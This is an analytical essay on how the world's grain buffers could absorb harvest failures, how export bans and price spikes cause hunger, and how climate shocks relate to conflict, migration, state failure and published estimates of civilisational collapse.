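People eat a little under 40% of the world's cereals directly and animals eat about a third, according to the OECD's *Cereals*. The rest goes to ethanol, starch, beer, seed and other uses.

Animal feed is by far the largest buffer, and farmers adjust it to prices without being told to. When the record 2025 crop made maize cheap, they fed their animals 33 million tonnes more of it, a rise of 4.5%, according to Turkish Agri News. When grain is expensive they feed less, though not immediately, because farmers do not slaughter their pigs at the first price rise.

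Governments have also forced the change, with different results. When a blockade cut off Denmark's imported feed in 1917, the government had farmers slaughter most of their pigs and gave people the barley and potatoes the pigs would have eaten. Copenhagen's death rate fell over the following year. Germany had hastily slaughtered millions of pigs in 1915, but much of the meat spoiled, and the country still went hungry in the "turnip winter" of 1916–17.

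Ethanol plants use roughly 200 million tonnes of grain a year, mostly American maize. Halving that would save about 70 million tonnes rather than 100 million, because the plants sell their leftovers as animal feed.

Cutting waste would help less in a food shortage than the amount wasted suggests. The OECD puts losses at 14 to 15% of cereal production, or more than 400 million tonnes, but much of this grain is lost in transport, storage and processing. Reducing these losses takes dry silos and better roads, which nobody can build in the months after a failed harvest.

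People can also replace one crop with another. They can eat the yellow maize grown for cattle, and families who cannot afford imported rice or wheat often switch to cassava or sorghum. Substitution works least well for rice, because little of it is traded internationally and hundreds of millions of people base every meal on it.

### Losing a tenth of the harvest

The FAO forecasts that farmers will harvest 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026 and that the world will use 2,974 million. If a tenth of the harvest failed, it would fall 274 million tonnes short of forecast use.

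The table shows how shortfalls of different sizes could be covered if people kept eating as much grain as before. The usable stores outside China are emptied first, then grain ethanol is cut by up to half, then feed is cut.

| Harvest loss | Shortfall (million tonnes) | From stores | From ethanol | From feed | Cut in feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, first year | 274 | 270 | 4 | 0 | None |
| 10%, second year | 274 | 0 | 70 | 204 | 20% |
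| 20%, first year | 574 | 270 | 70 | 234 | 23% |
| 20%, second year | 574 | 0 | 70 | 504 | 50% |
| 30%, first year | 874 | 270 | 70 | 534 | 53% |

The world could lose a tenth of its cereals two years in a row and still have as much grain for people to eat as before. Meat, milk and eggs would become scarcer in the second year, but animals return only about a ninth of the calories in their feed, so the loss of calories would be small.

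The sums are pessimistic in counting China's lost harvest among the losses the rest of the world must cover, because China could probably cover it from its own grain stocks. They also leave out any response from farmers, who planted more after the price rises of 2007–08 and raised the 2008 cereal harvest by about 7%.

They are very optimistic in another respect, because they assume that every spare tonne of food goes to whoever is short of it, whether or not that person can pay.

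### Hungry beside full stores

The record 2025 harvest came to about a kilogram of grain per person per day, or around 3,400 kilocalories, which is more than almost anyone needs. Yet 645 million people went hungry that year, according to Patel (2026) in *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, a newsletter on the UN's annual hunger figures. The number of hungry people had fallen for the third year in a row.

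The classic explanation of famine, from the economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981), is that people starve when they can no longer grow, buy or otherwise obtain food, which can happen even when there is plenty nearby. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods left farm labourers without work while rice prices soared, and many starved even though the country had more food per person than in the year before or after.

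Sen also argued that the 1943 Bengal famine, which killed two to three million people, followed a harvest only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Critics reply that official figures missed much of the damage from a rice disease, and they may be right. Either way, the shortage does not fully explain the deaths, because wartime spending had raised prices beyond what labourers could afford and other Indian provinces had restricted rice sales to Bengal.

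A price rise does most harm to people who are already poor. Suppose a rich family spends 1% of its income on the grain in its food, and a poor family spends 30%. If grain prices double, the rich family can eat as before by spending another 1% of its income, while the poor family must find another 30% or eat less. Without government help, the poor family will cut its meals long before the cattle raised for the rich family's beef get less grain.

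### Why export bans make a shortage worse

A government that bans grain exports keeps its own prices down, but its people then have no reason to use less grain. Everyone else has to cut back by more. As a rough rule:

Price rise ≈ shortfall ÷ (responsiveness × share of the market open to world prices)

Responsiveness here means the percentage by which use falls when prices rise by 1%. For grain it is very low, and 0.2 is a high estimate. At 0.2, a 2% shortfall would raise prices by about 10%. If governments shielded half of the world market from the increase, prices in the other half would rise by about 20%. Importers who see prices climbing may also buy more than they need, which is sensible for each of them but raises prices further for everyone.

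Export bans and other policies that shield domestic markets caused an estimated 45% of the rise in world rice prices in 2007–08 and 30% of the rise in wheat prices, according to the FAO release *State of Agricultural Commodity Markets explores how best to cope with shocks*, which covers its 2026 report on trade.

### The price shocks of 2007–08, 2010–11 and 2022

Grain stocks were low in 2007, oil was expensive, drought had hit Australia's wheat, and the United States was turning more and more maize into ethanol. India restricted rice exports in October, and Vietnam and others followed. Rice roughly tripled in price in about six months, although the world was not short of it. The panic subsided in May 2008, when word spread that Japan might sell rice from its stores to the Philippines. Prices began to fall although Japan had shipped hardly any.

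The number of people who went hungry is less clear. In 2009 the FAO announced that more than a billion people were undernourished, but it later revised its method and the spike disappeared from its estimates. One reason is that China, India and other large countries had kept prices down at home, which protected their own poor at other countries' expense.

In the summer of 2010, heat, drought and fire ruined much of Russia's wheat. The crop fell by about a third, from 62 million tonnes in 2009 to 42 million, which is a larger loss than the 17% the UK government reports. Russia banned exports from August until the following July. World wheat production fell by only about 6%, yet the price more than doubled between June 2010 and February 2011. World Bank economists estimated that rising food prices pushed a net 44 million people into extreme poverty in the second half of 2010.

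Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 threatened more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and the FAO's food price index reached a record that March. At the peak, governments were restricting about 17% of internationally traded calories, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute, close to the 16% in 2007–08. But farmers elsewhere had grain to sell, a deal reopened Ukraine's ports that summer, and wheat prices had fallen back to near their pre-war level by autumn. The number of hungry people worldwide barely changed between 2021 and 2022, although it rose in Africa.

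India then caused a second shock by itself when it banned exports of most white rice in July 2023, and rice prices climbed to their highest in about 15 years. After India lifted its restrictions, prices fell to a nine-year low in October 2025, the OECD reports.

Governments can do better. During the pandemic they restricted only 8% of traded calories, and for shorter periods, according to the FAO.

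### Three shocks at once in 2026

The war with Iran sharply reduced fertiliser supplies, fighting disrupted grain shipments from the Black Sea, and one of the strongest El Niños since 1950 was developing, but the food price index still peaked well below its 2022 record. In November it stood at 132.0 points, 5.4% higher than a year earlier but 17.6% below the March 2022 peak, according to 李. Good wheat harvests in Egypt, Morocco and Turkey helped by reducing those countries' import needs.

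Máximo Torero of the FAO thinks this shock is harder to absorb than the one in 2022, according to Xinhua's *FAO chief economist calls for global cooperation on food security* (2026). In 2022, other exporters could quickly replace Ukraine's missing grain, but new fertiliser plants take five to ten years to build. He says that prices have risen because traders fear a shortage, not because there is one, and that the rise will reach shoppers from the end of the year.

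The July edition of AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026) describes a model of what an oil price of $115 a barrel in 2026 would do to farming. Farm prices would be 4.5% higher than otherwise in 2026 and 8.3% higher in 2027, because the next harvest shrinks when farmers cannot afford enough fertiliser this season. South Africa would lose about 5% of its cereals in both years, and India about 2%.

Expensive oil made biofuel more attractive, so more crops went to fuel instead of being released as food. Indonesia, which supplies half of the world's palm oil exports, raised the share of palm-based fuel in its diesel from 40 to 50%. India set aside more rice for ethanol, according to the Food Security Portal's *Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) Market Monitor June 2026* (2026), in a year when the world's rice harvest was shrinking. An energy crisis that also damages harvests could therefore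 divert crops from food to fuel just when the worked example needs ethanol plants to release them.

### Models of bigger failures

Alison Heslin and colleagues simulated a repeat of the 1930s Dust Bowl in 2020, with four years of equally steep losses in American wheat harvests. In the simulation, the United States used up 94% of its wheat reserves, and global reserves fell by 31% as importers drew on their own stores to replace American wheat. The reserves covered the shortfall, but they would have been badly depleted going into a fifth bad year.

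A worldwide loss is harder to absorb. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues modelled the cooling that would follow a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which can serve as a test case for any sudden failure across many breadbaskets. In their model, production of the main staples fell by about 12% in the worst year and stayed low for several years. Stores and trade covered most of the first year's loss, but by the fifth year, 71 countries with 1.3 billion people had at least 20% less maize and wheat than before. This includes grain used as animal feed, so countries with many animals could have protected people's meals by cutting feed, but many of the 71 are poor and have little feed to cut.

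Estimates for weather alone are smaller. Tomoko Hasegawa and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a once-in-a-century bad year in 2050 would put 11 to 36% more people at risk of hunger than a normal year, depending partly on emissions. If 500 million people were at risk in a normal year, that would be 55 to 180 million more. In the FAO simulation of a strong El Niño, export restrictions added 21.4 million people to those the weather had already made hungry.

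In 2015, experts working for the insurance market Lloyd's of London imagined a worse year, in which harvests of the four main staples fell by 7 to 11% at once. They expected wheat, maize and soya to cost four times as much as in 2000, though they based this on judgement rather than a model. In the worked example, stores alone nearly cover a loss of that size. The difference between the two cases comes almost entirely from panic, export bans and who can afford to buy.

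### Food without farms

If harvests stayed low for years, factories and seaweed farms might supply some of the missing food. ALLFED, a charity that plans for global food disasters, has studied seaweed grown on ropes at sea, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and bacteria fed on natural gas. Juan García Martínez and colleagues estimated that gas-fed bacteria could supply 7 to 11% of the world's protein needs within a year of starting, if builders worked around the clock. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated that seaweed could reach the equivalent of 45% of people's food needs in 9 to 14 months. Most of it would have to be used for animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat in bulk.

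These plans call for a crash programme that no country has rehearsed. Bacteria can also grow on hydrogen made with electricity, but feeding a billion people this way would take about a seventh of the world's electricity, assuming a fifth of the energy ended up as food. Lab-grown meat does not yet help, because its cells feed on sugars and amino acids that mostly come from crops. The UK government lists it with insect protein among technologies that need a lot more research and investment. For a shortage lasting a year or two, cutting animal feed is faster and far cheaper.

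### Who runs out first

The most exposed countries import much of their grain from a few suppliers, have small grain reserves and little foreign currency, and have many people who already spend most of their income on food. Yemen, Somalia, Sudan, Haiti and Afghanistan fit most of this description. Torero expects African importers, some Asian importers and small island states to suffer first.

The FAO found that exports along a given trade route usually take up to six months to recover from a shock. That is too long for a country with only a few weeks' grain in store. Lebanon had only about a month's wheat when Russia invaded Ukraine, because the 2020 explosion in Beirut's port had wrecked its main silos. Somalia was already in a long drought when the war began, and had been buying nearly all its wheat from Russia and Ukraine. Researchers later estimated that 43,000 more people than usual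 died there in 2022, a year when the world's cereal harvest fell by about 1%.

The world as a whole is much further from its limits. If it lost about 20% of its harvest in one year, there would be enough grain for people only if governments and farmers quickly cut animal feed by about a quarter. Losing 10% a year for several years would require an equally quick cut of about a fifth. A second year of 20% losses, or a single year of 30% losses, would require them to halve feed, and mass famine would then be hard to avoid even with good planning. The largest one-year fall since 1961 was under 5%, and a 10% loss in all four main maize exporters at once would cause a smaller fall than that. These buffers could absorb shocks several times worse than any on record, but they protect people in rich countries, and in countries with large grain stores, far better than people in Somalia.

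## From hunger and heat to state failure

Somalia's parliament elected a new president in May 2022, during a deadly drought, and the outgoing president accepted the result. Even there, hunger did not cause the state to collapse. Failed harvests could bring down civilisation only if hungry people revolted, fought or fled on a scale their governments could not handle, in one country after another.

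### A map with a gap at the end

In *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming* (2024, first published 2021), Richards, Lupton and Allwood mapped the links between climate change, food shortages and societal collapse. No modern society has collapsed in the way that ancient ones did, so for modern evidence they looked for studies of three things that often went with ancient collapses: starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration.

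Researchers went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 studies that used data from 1990 onwards. They drew a diagram of causes and effects for each study, then merged the 41 diagrams into one, which reduced about 950 variables to 39 and about 1,150 links to 105. They drew thicker arrows for links that more studies had examined.

| Effect of food shortages | Studies | Main method | Do researchers know how bad a shortage must be? |
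|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | 9 | Interviews and surveys | Yes |
| Deaths in conflict | 20 | Statistics | No |
| Emigration | 12 | Interviews and surveys | No |
| Breakdown of government and economy | Not searched for | None | No |

The link from food shortages to starvation is the best established, because doctors know how much food a body needs. The link to conflict is the most studied, but it has no known threshold. No one has studied the final link, from death, war and emigration to the collapse of a society.

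A thick arrow on the map means that many researchers have studied a link, not that the link is strong. Where studies disagreed about how one thing affected another, Richards and colleagues adopted the majority view, so the map does not show the disagreement. It contains 32,000 feedback loops, but many of them may be too weak to matter, and the map does not measure their strength or how long they take to have an effect. It also leaves out the loss of political institutions, the step that would turn a disaster into a collapse.

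Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023), in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, modelled deaths from hunger country by country. But their scenario, which they call artificial, has 8 to 12°C of warming or more by 2100, several times current projections.

### Food prices and unrest

The hungriest people rarely riot. China's famine of 1959–61 killed perhaps 30 million people, and the Communist Party still governs. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand. Ethiopia's emperor fell in 1974 after hiding a famine, but the soldiers who deposed him were also angry about their pay, and they took over the state rather than destroying it.

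Sharp price rises in cities are more likely to bring people onto the streets. Marc Bellemare compared monthly world food prices from 1990 to 2011 with the number of news reports about food-related unrest. Because unrest might also raise prices, he used natural disasters to identify price rises that unrest had not caused. He found that higher prices led to more unrest, but price swings alone did not. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard studied protests in 55 African and Asian cities and found that high world food prices led to more protests in democracies than in dictatorships, where protest is more dangerous and governments often keep city food cheap.

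In 2011 Marco Lagi and colleagues proposed a food price threshold above which riots become likely. Riots had clustered in 2008 and 2011, when the FAO's food price index was above 210. The FAO has since rescaled the index, and the same level is now about 120. Prices have been near or above that level almost continuously since 2021, so the threshold is little help in predicting when riots will break out.

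The Arab Spring is the main example of food prices contributing to revolution. Wheat prices doubled in the months before Tunisia's president fled in January 2011, and "bread" was the first word of the Egyptian protesters' best-known slogan. Some researchers blamed droughts in Russia and China. *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (Selby, Dahi and colleagues, 2017) mentions this argument but doesn't test it.

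The link is weaker than the timing suggests. Egypt's government subsidised bread and had not raised the price of a loaf since 1989, so many poor Egyptians were partly shielded from the world price. Protesters in both countries were also angry about unemployment, corruption and the police. The price rise hit the whole region, but only four rulers fell, and only Libya, Syria and Yemen had long civil wars. Food prices may help explain why protests spread in early 2011, but not why only some states failed.

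Most food price shocks have not caused states to fail. Food riots broke out in dozens of countries in 2007–08, and those in Haiti led to the prime minister's dismissal. In 2022, food prices in Sri Lanka were about 80% higher than a year earlier, after the government had run out of foreign currency and briefly banned chemical fertiliser. Crowds stormed the president's residence and he fled, but parliament chose a successor and the country held a normal election two years later.

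### Climate and civil war

The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025), a review of the research, describes several ways in which bad weather could lead to war. Farmers who have lost their income give up less by joining a rebel group. Hardship can sharpen grievances against the government or a neighbouring people. A weak state is less able to deter rebels or help the victims. The review concludes that social and political conditions determine whether violence follows.

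Researchers argued for years over how much climate affects armed conflict. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 leading scholars who had reached different conclusions, each for six to eight hours, and then brought them together for two days. The scholars' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century.

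They also ranked 16 causes of conflict. They judged poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of war the most important. Climate came near the bottom, and they were more uncertain about its influence than about that of any other cause.

The scholars estimated a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance for 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. These estimates assume that countries stay as poor or rich as they are now, so they are probably too high for places that develop and too low for places that decline. They cover only wars within countries, not wars between states.

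In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, objects that the study blurs the effects of climate with those of climate change. The 3 to 20% includes ordinary droughts and El Niño years that would have happened anyway, so the share due to human-caused warming must be smaller.

Newer statistics also suggest that warming has a modest effect on conflict. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in *Climate change and conflict*, describe a 2024 analysis that combined 80 studies, more than twice as many as their earlier ones. They found a smaller effect of temperature than before, and estimated that the warming expected by 2050 would increase conflict between groups by 4.9 to 9.8%. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving a government in 2024, the most since 1946. An increase of 4.9 to 9.8% would add three to six conflicts.

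That estimate is based on how people react to unusually hot or dry spells. The IGC, a research centre on economic growth, warns that people may react differently to decades of change than to a short shock. They could adapt to gradual warming, or repeated shocks could wear them down.

Help for people who lose their income can also weaken the link. Burke and colleagues cite studies from India, Mexico and Indonesia in which bad weather increased violence or suicides less where governments had introduced job guarantees or cash payments, although in Mexico the benefit wore off within five years. Irrigation had a similar effect in Indonesia. *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (2024), by the same researchers and Joel Ferguson, found that heat raised the risk of conflict much less in richer African countries than in poorer ones.

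Foreign aid can do the same job for governments that lack money. A famine killed about a quarter of a million Somalis in 2010–12, but when the rains failed again in 2016–17, donors sent help sooner and the country avoided famine. This protection is now weaker. The World Food Programme, the UN's main supplier of food aid, expected 40% less money in 2025 than in 2024, mostly because the United States and other donors had cut their aid.

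The most worrying recent result is about how war and poverty worsen each other. Ferguson, Burke and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* that high emissions would add 12 percentage points to the share of African countries whose economies shrink over this century. That is six or seven of the continent's 54 countries. They also estimate that the incidence of conflict would rise by 5 percentage points, and that about four-fifths of that increase would come from the way war and poverty worsen each other.

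The Ehrlichs described such loops without measuring them, so the estimate is an advance. But it is very uncertain, with a range of 0.2 to 13 percentage points for conflict, and it assumes higher emissions than current policies imply. If several African countries became trapped in war and poverty, the result would be local collapses and terrible suffering for tens of millions of people, but other regions depend little on these countries' economies.

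### The argument about Syria

Syria is the most often cited case. In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (2015), Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that human influence on the climate had made a drought as severe as that of 2007–10 two to three times more likely. In their account, the drought ruined farmers in the north-east, and as many as 1.5 million people moved to the cities, where they added to the pressures that led to the uprising of 2011.

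Selby and colleagues examined each step and found little merit in any of them.

- **The drought.** The north-east was extremely dry in 2007–08, when the town of Deir ez-Zor got 12% of its usual rain. But Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than usual, and Dara'a, where the uprising began, had close to its average. By 2009–10 rainfall in the north-east was back to about normal. Kelley and colleagues had analysed a region that also takes in parts of 14 other countries, and only a fifth of its rainfall records show a significant long-term decline.
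- **The migration.** UN agencies put the number who left at 40,000 to 60,000 families, or roughly 300,000 people. Many had other reasons to leave, because in 2008 the government cut fuel subsidies and the price of the diesel that farmers used to pump water more than tripled. In a follow-up, *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II*, Selby traces the farming crisis mainly to the failure of the state's whole model of development.
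- **The unrest.** Selby and colleagues found no solid evidence that migrants from the drought helped to start the war. The first large protests followed the arrest and torture of schoolboys who had painted slogans on a wall.

Selby and colleagues are convincing about migration and unrest. But climate change may have worsened the drought more than they allow, because they looked at rainfall, and heat dries the soil even when rainfall is normal. In 2023 the research group World Weather Attribution estimated that warming had made a later drought in the Tigris and Euphrates basin about 25 times more likely, mostly through heat. This estimate does not show how much warming contributed to the earlier drought.

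Part of the disagreement is about wording. People have called climate change the spark of the war, its main cause, a significant contributor and a contributor of unknown importance. Selby and colleagues point out that nobody could disprove the last claim. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues later wrote that it was impossible to know whether the drought was a primary or substantial factor, so they do not defend the strongest claims.

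Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, put a number on the contribution. They took Kelley's figures for the drought as correct. Winter rain was 2.48 standard deviations below normal, a measure of how unusual it was, and 1.08 of those came from human-caused climate change. Studies of many countries suggested that each standard deviation of drought raises the risk of conflict by 3.54%:

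1.08 × 3.54% ≈ 3.8%

Their main estimate is 3.6%, with a range of 1.1 to 7.3%. If Syria's chance of civil war without the drought had been 20%, climate change would have raised it to about 20.7%. The true figure could be higher because the estimate leaves out the unusual heat of those years, or lower if Selby and colleagues are right about the rain.

Climate change can raise the risk of war without being the main cause. A drought can become twice as likely without war becoming twice as likely. The Center for Climate & Security (2019), an American think tank whose staff wrote the first influential account of the Syrian drought, describes climate change as "loading the dice". If climate change raises the number of wars from 10 to 11, it is responsible for one additional war, but nobody can tell which one, and each of the 11 had other causes.

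### Heat, and how far people move

Kemp and colleagues mapped the places projected to average more than 29°C by 2070, home to some 2 billion people, against an index of fragile states and the capitals of countries with nuclear weapons. But the index is based on governments as they were in 2021, and many states that were fragile 50 years ago, such as South Korea and Bangladesh, have since become much stronger.

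The date of 2070 is too early for the world's current path. In 2023 Tim Lenton and colleagues made a similar calculation for 2.7°C of warming, about what current policies would lead to. They also estimated about 2 billion people, but at the end of the century. If warming stopped at 1.5°C, the number would be about a fifth as large.

These are the numbers of people who would live in such heat if nobody moved, so they are not forecasts of migration. Only 0.8% of the world's land is that hot today. People who work outdoors and cannot afford air conditioning would suffer most, and the heat would also harm crops.

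Most people who move because of the environment do not go far. Disasters caused about 46 million displacements within countries in 2024, according to the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre. About 10 million people were still displaced by disasters at the end of the year, so most had gone home. In 2021 World Bank researchers projected that slower changes, such as failing crops and water shortages, could make between 44 and 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050. The number depends mostly on emissions and on how poor and unequal countries are.

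Moving abroad costs money, and bad harvests leave people with less of it. Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri found in 2016 that rising temperatures had increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest. People who flee wars cross borders, but about two-thirds of the world's refugees are in a country next to their own.

This makes it very unlikely that waves of hundreds of millions of people will arrive in Europe or North America. It also puts the pressure on the countries least able to bear it, since a failing state's neighbours are often poor, hot and short of water themselves.

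### Rapa Nui, the Maya and the Late Bronze Age

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, used to be the standard warning about ecological collapse. The geographer Jared Diamond popularised the story that the islanders cut down all their trees, starved, fought and lost most of their population before Europeans arrived in 1722. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested this with DNA from 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A population crash leaves people more closely related to one another. The DNA showed a small founding population in the 13th century and then steady growth, with no sign of a crash in the 1600s.

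Easter Island lost its forest, but its people adapted by growing sweet potatoes in gardens covered with stones, which kept in moisture and released nutrients. The greater disaster came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders and smallpox killed many of the rest. By 1877 only about 110 remained. The island is evidence that a society can survive the collapse of its main ecosystem, though it had only a few thousand people to feed.

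Lyon and colleagues also treat the collapse of the Maya as a myth, but the evidence for a real breakdown there is much better. Between about 750 and 1000 CE, people abandoned most of the great cities in the south of the Maya region, and kings stopped putting up monuments. In 2018 Nicholas Evans and colleagues studied the chemistry of mud from a Mexican lake and estimated that rainfall had fallen by about half during the worst period. The Maya states failed, but the people survived, and millions still speak Mayan languages.

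Drought was not the only cause. In the west, wars between kingdoms had emptied some cities before the worst droughts began. Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, prospered while southern cities were failing. If lack of rain alone had decided which cities fell, the northern ones should have fallen first.

The Late Bronze Age is the closest ancient parallel to today's connected world. Around 1200 BCE, Greek palace kingdoms, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey and the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast all fell within a few decades. They had traded copper, tin and grain with one another and with Egypt. In 2023, Sturt Manning and colleagues found from juniper tree rings that central Turkey had three exceptionally dry years in a row in about 1198–1196 BCE, close to when the Hittites abandoned their capital. The Hittites stored grain in huge pits and had survived dry years before, but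 three in a row could have emptied their stores.

Invaders, rebellions and earthquakes also did damage, and archaeologists disagree about which mattered most. This is the best ancient example of a collapse spreading, but several neighbours held out. Egypt fought off the invaders and survived as a weaker state, and the Phoenician cities on the coast of Lebanon recovered and later grew rich from trade.

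### Two readings of the same history

Past collapses rarely had climate as their only cause. This may mean that societies usually adapt, or that even mild shocks can topple weak ones. Steel and colleagues add that past societies mostly lived in an unusually stable climate, so their record may be a poor guide to a much hotter one.

The evidence fits both readings, and a list of collapses cannot show which matters more. For that, archaeologists would also need to count the societies that faced similar droughts and carried on. Richards and colleagues found that nobody had worked out how often climate was to blame compared with other causes. Philip Riris and colleagues came closest in 2024, using population records from 16 regions over 30,000 years. Populations often shrank after shocks, including changes in climate, but those that had experienced more downturns resisted later ones better and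 recovered faster.

In the coming decades, climate shocks are more likely to cause state failure where governments are already weak. Rich, well-governed states have faced severe droughts, floods and heatwaves without breaking down. Haiti, Sudan and Yemen are so weak that a shock another country would survive could destroy what remains of their governments.

### How one failure could cause another

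Kemp and colleagues expect a worldwide breakdown to begin in one region and then spread, because failure everywhere at once is unlikely. It could spread in several ways besides food export bans.

State failure can spread to neighbouring countries when fighters, weapons and refugees cross borders. The worst modern case began with the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Around two million people fled, including many of the killers, and Rwanda's new army pursued them into what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The wars that followed drew in troops from more than half a dozen African countries and may have killed millions of people, mostly through disease and hunger. After Libya's government fell in 2011, fighters returned to Mali with Libyan weapons and helped to split the country. In neither case did state failure spread beyond the region.

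Migration can also change politics far from the original disaster. Steel and colleagues point to the rise of right-wing populism in Europe after Syrian refugees arrived. Elias Dinas and colleagues found that Greek islands where many refugees landed in 2015 gave the far-right Golden Dawn party about 2 percentage points more of the vote than similar islands where few did. Hostile politics can reduce foreign aid and cooperation on emissions, which would make later local collapses more likely. But European governments kept order throughout, and so did Turkey, which took in more than three million Syrians.

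Financial trouble could spread faster, although probably not from the most fragile states. Low-income countries produce less than 1% of the world's output, so their bankruptcies would do little harm to the world's banks. A climate-related financial crisis would more likely start in a rich country, for example if insurers stopped covering a long stretch of coast and house prices there fell. Kemp and colleagues note that economists have written far more about the average cost of warming than about the chance of a global financial crisis.

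Most fragile states import food rather than export it. If several of them collapsed, millions of their people could starve, but harvests elsewhere would be much the same. This is an important reason local collapses do not automatically add up to a civilisational one. The danger would be much greater if a major grain exporter failed, but the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union are among the most stable places in the world.

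War between nuclear powers could turn a regional crisis into a worldwide one, because smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and cut harvests everywhere. People worry most about India and Pakistan. Pakistan depends on the Indus and its tributaries for most of its irrigation, and several of these rivers flow through territory that India controls. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that had divided the rivers since 1960. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and the two countries fought for four days in May.

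The attack, not a drought, started that crisis, and India does not yet have the dams to hold back much of the water. Countries have usually settled disputes over rivers without fighting. Aaron Wolf, a geographer at Oregon State University, found only one war in recorded history that was plainly about water, between two Mesopotamian cities about 4,500 years ago. But India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and as glaciers shrink, a dry year in the Indus basin could make their next crisis harder to calm.

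Pakistan has already survived severe floods followed by a financial crisis. The floods, in 2022, affected 33 million people and caused more than $30 billion of damage and lost income. The next year the government came close to defaulting on its debts, and prices rose by 38% in the 12 months to May. The country did not break up, the army kept control of its nuclear weapons, and a loan from the International Monetary Fund prevented a default.

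## Published estimates of the risk

Hardly anyone has estimated the chance that ecological damage or warming will cause civilisation to collapse by 2060. Bologna and Aquino put it at 90%, but their model deserves very little weight. Most published estimates are for something worse, such as human extinction, or something milder, such as a fall in income, and many cover the period to 2100.

### Odds of an existential catastrophe

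The most quoted odds come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), and thought other extreme environmental damage was about as dangerous. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which people never recover.

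These figures are personal judgements. Ord thought that many coasts would remain habitable even after 20°C of warming, but he allowed for dangers that nobody has thought of. In a passage that appears in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. They are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

Ord argues in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from about four years after the book, that the risk has since fallen, though he gives no new odds. Countries are emitting much less than the worst pathways assumed. Scientists have also narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to give a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. Its likely range is now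 2.5 to 4°C, with only a 5% chance of more than 5°C.

Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026), in *Parasol Lost*, think the true sensitivity is near the top of the panel's range. Air pollution reflects sunlight and has been offsetting about 0.5°C of warming. Satellite measurements suggest that cleaner air is removing this cooling faster than models assumed, so greenhouse gases may be heating the planet more than scientists thought. Their estimate may be right, but a sensitivity of around 4°C would still be below the extreme values that worried Ord most.

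The chance of an existential catastrophe can be tiny even if collapse is fairly likely. If an existential catastrophe could happen only through collapse, and half of all collapses were permanent, Ord's 1 in 1,000 would imply a 0.2% chance of collapse. If only 1 in 100 were permanent, it would imply 10%. Under the same two assumptions, Halstead's 1 in 100,000, which also covers only permanent disasters, would imply 0.002% and 0.1%. Nobody knows how often a worldwide collapse would be permanent, because none has ever happened.

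### Forecasters and experts

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a four-month tournament in 2022 that brought together specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers asked about nuclear weapons, biology and AI, so the tournament produced odds of a catastrophe from all causes together but none for climate change. After months of debate, the two groups' views had barely converged.

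Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. One question in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is about what would cause such a catastrophe if one happened. By August 2025, 279 people had contributed, giving a 10% chance that the cause would be climate change or an attempt to engineer the climate, with a range of 2 to 40%. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 30%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% chance of one caused by climate change or climate engineering by 2100.

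In December 2024 the crowd put climate's share at 5%, which would give an estimate of 1.5%. No new evidence in those eight months justified doubling the figure. Forecasters also cannot find out who was right until 2100, so they have little reason to work hard on the answer.

Mark Lynas, a British writer on climate, estimated on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the chance of civilisational collapse is 30 to 40% at 3°C of warming, 60% at 4°C and 90% at 5°C. Since the chance of reaching 3°C this century is slightly less than 50%, these odds imply roughly a 15 to 20% chance of collapse by 2100. Lynas believed that 3°C would wipe out American farming, but Joshua Elliott, who co-wrote the study Lynas cited for this, said he had misread it.

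| Source | Outcome | Cause | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Climate change | 0.1% |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe | Climate change, by indirect routes | 0.001% |
| Tournament, experts | Catastrophe by 2100 | Any | 20% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Any | 9% |
| Metaculus | A tenth of humanity lost within five years, by 2100 | Climate change or climate engineering | 1.5–3% |
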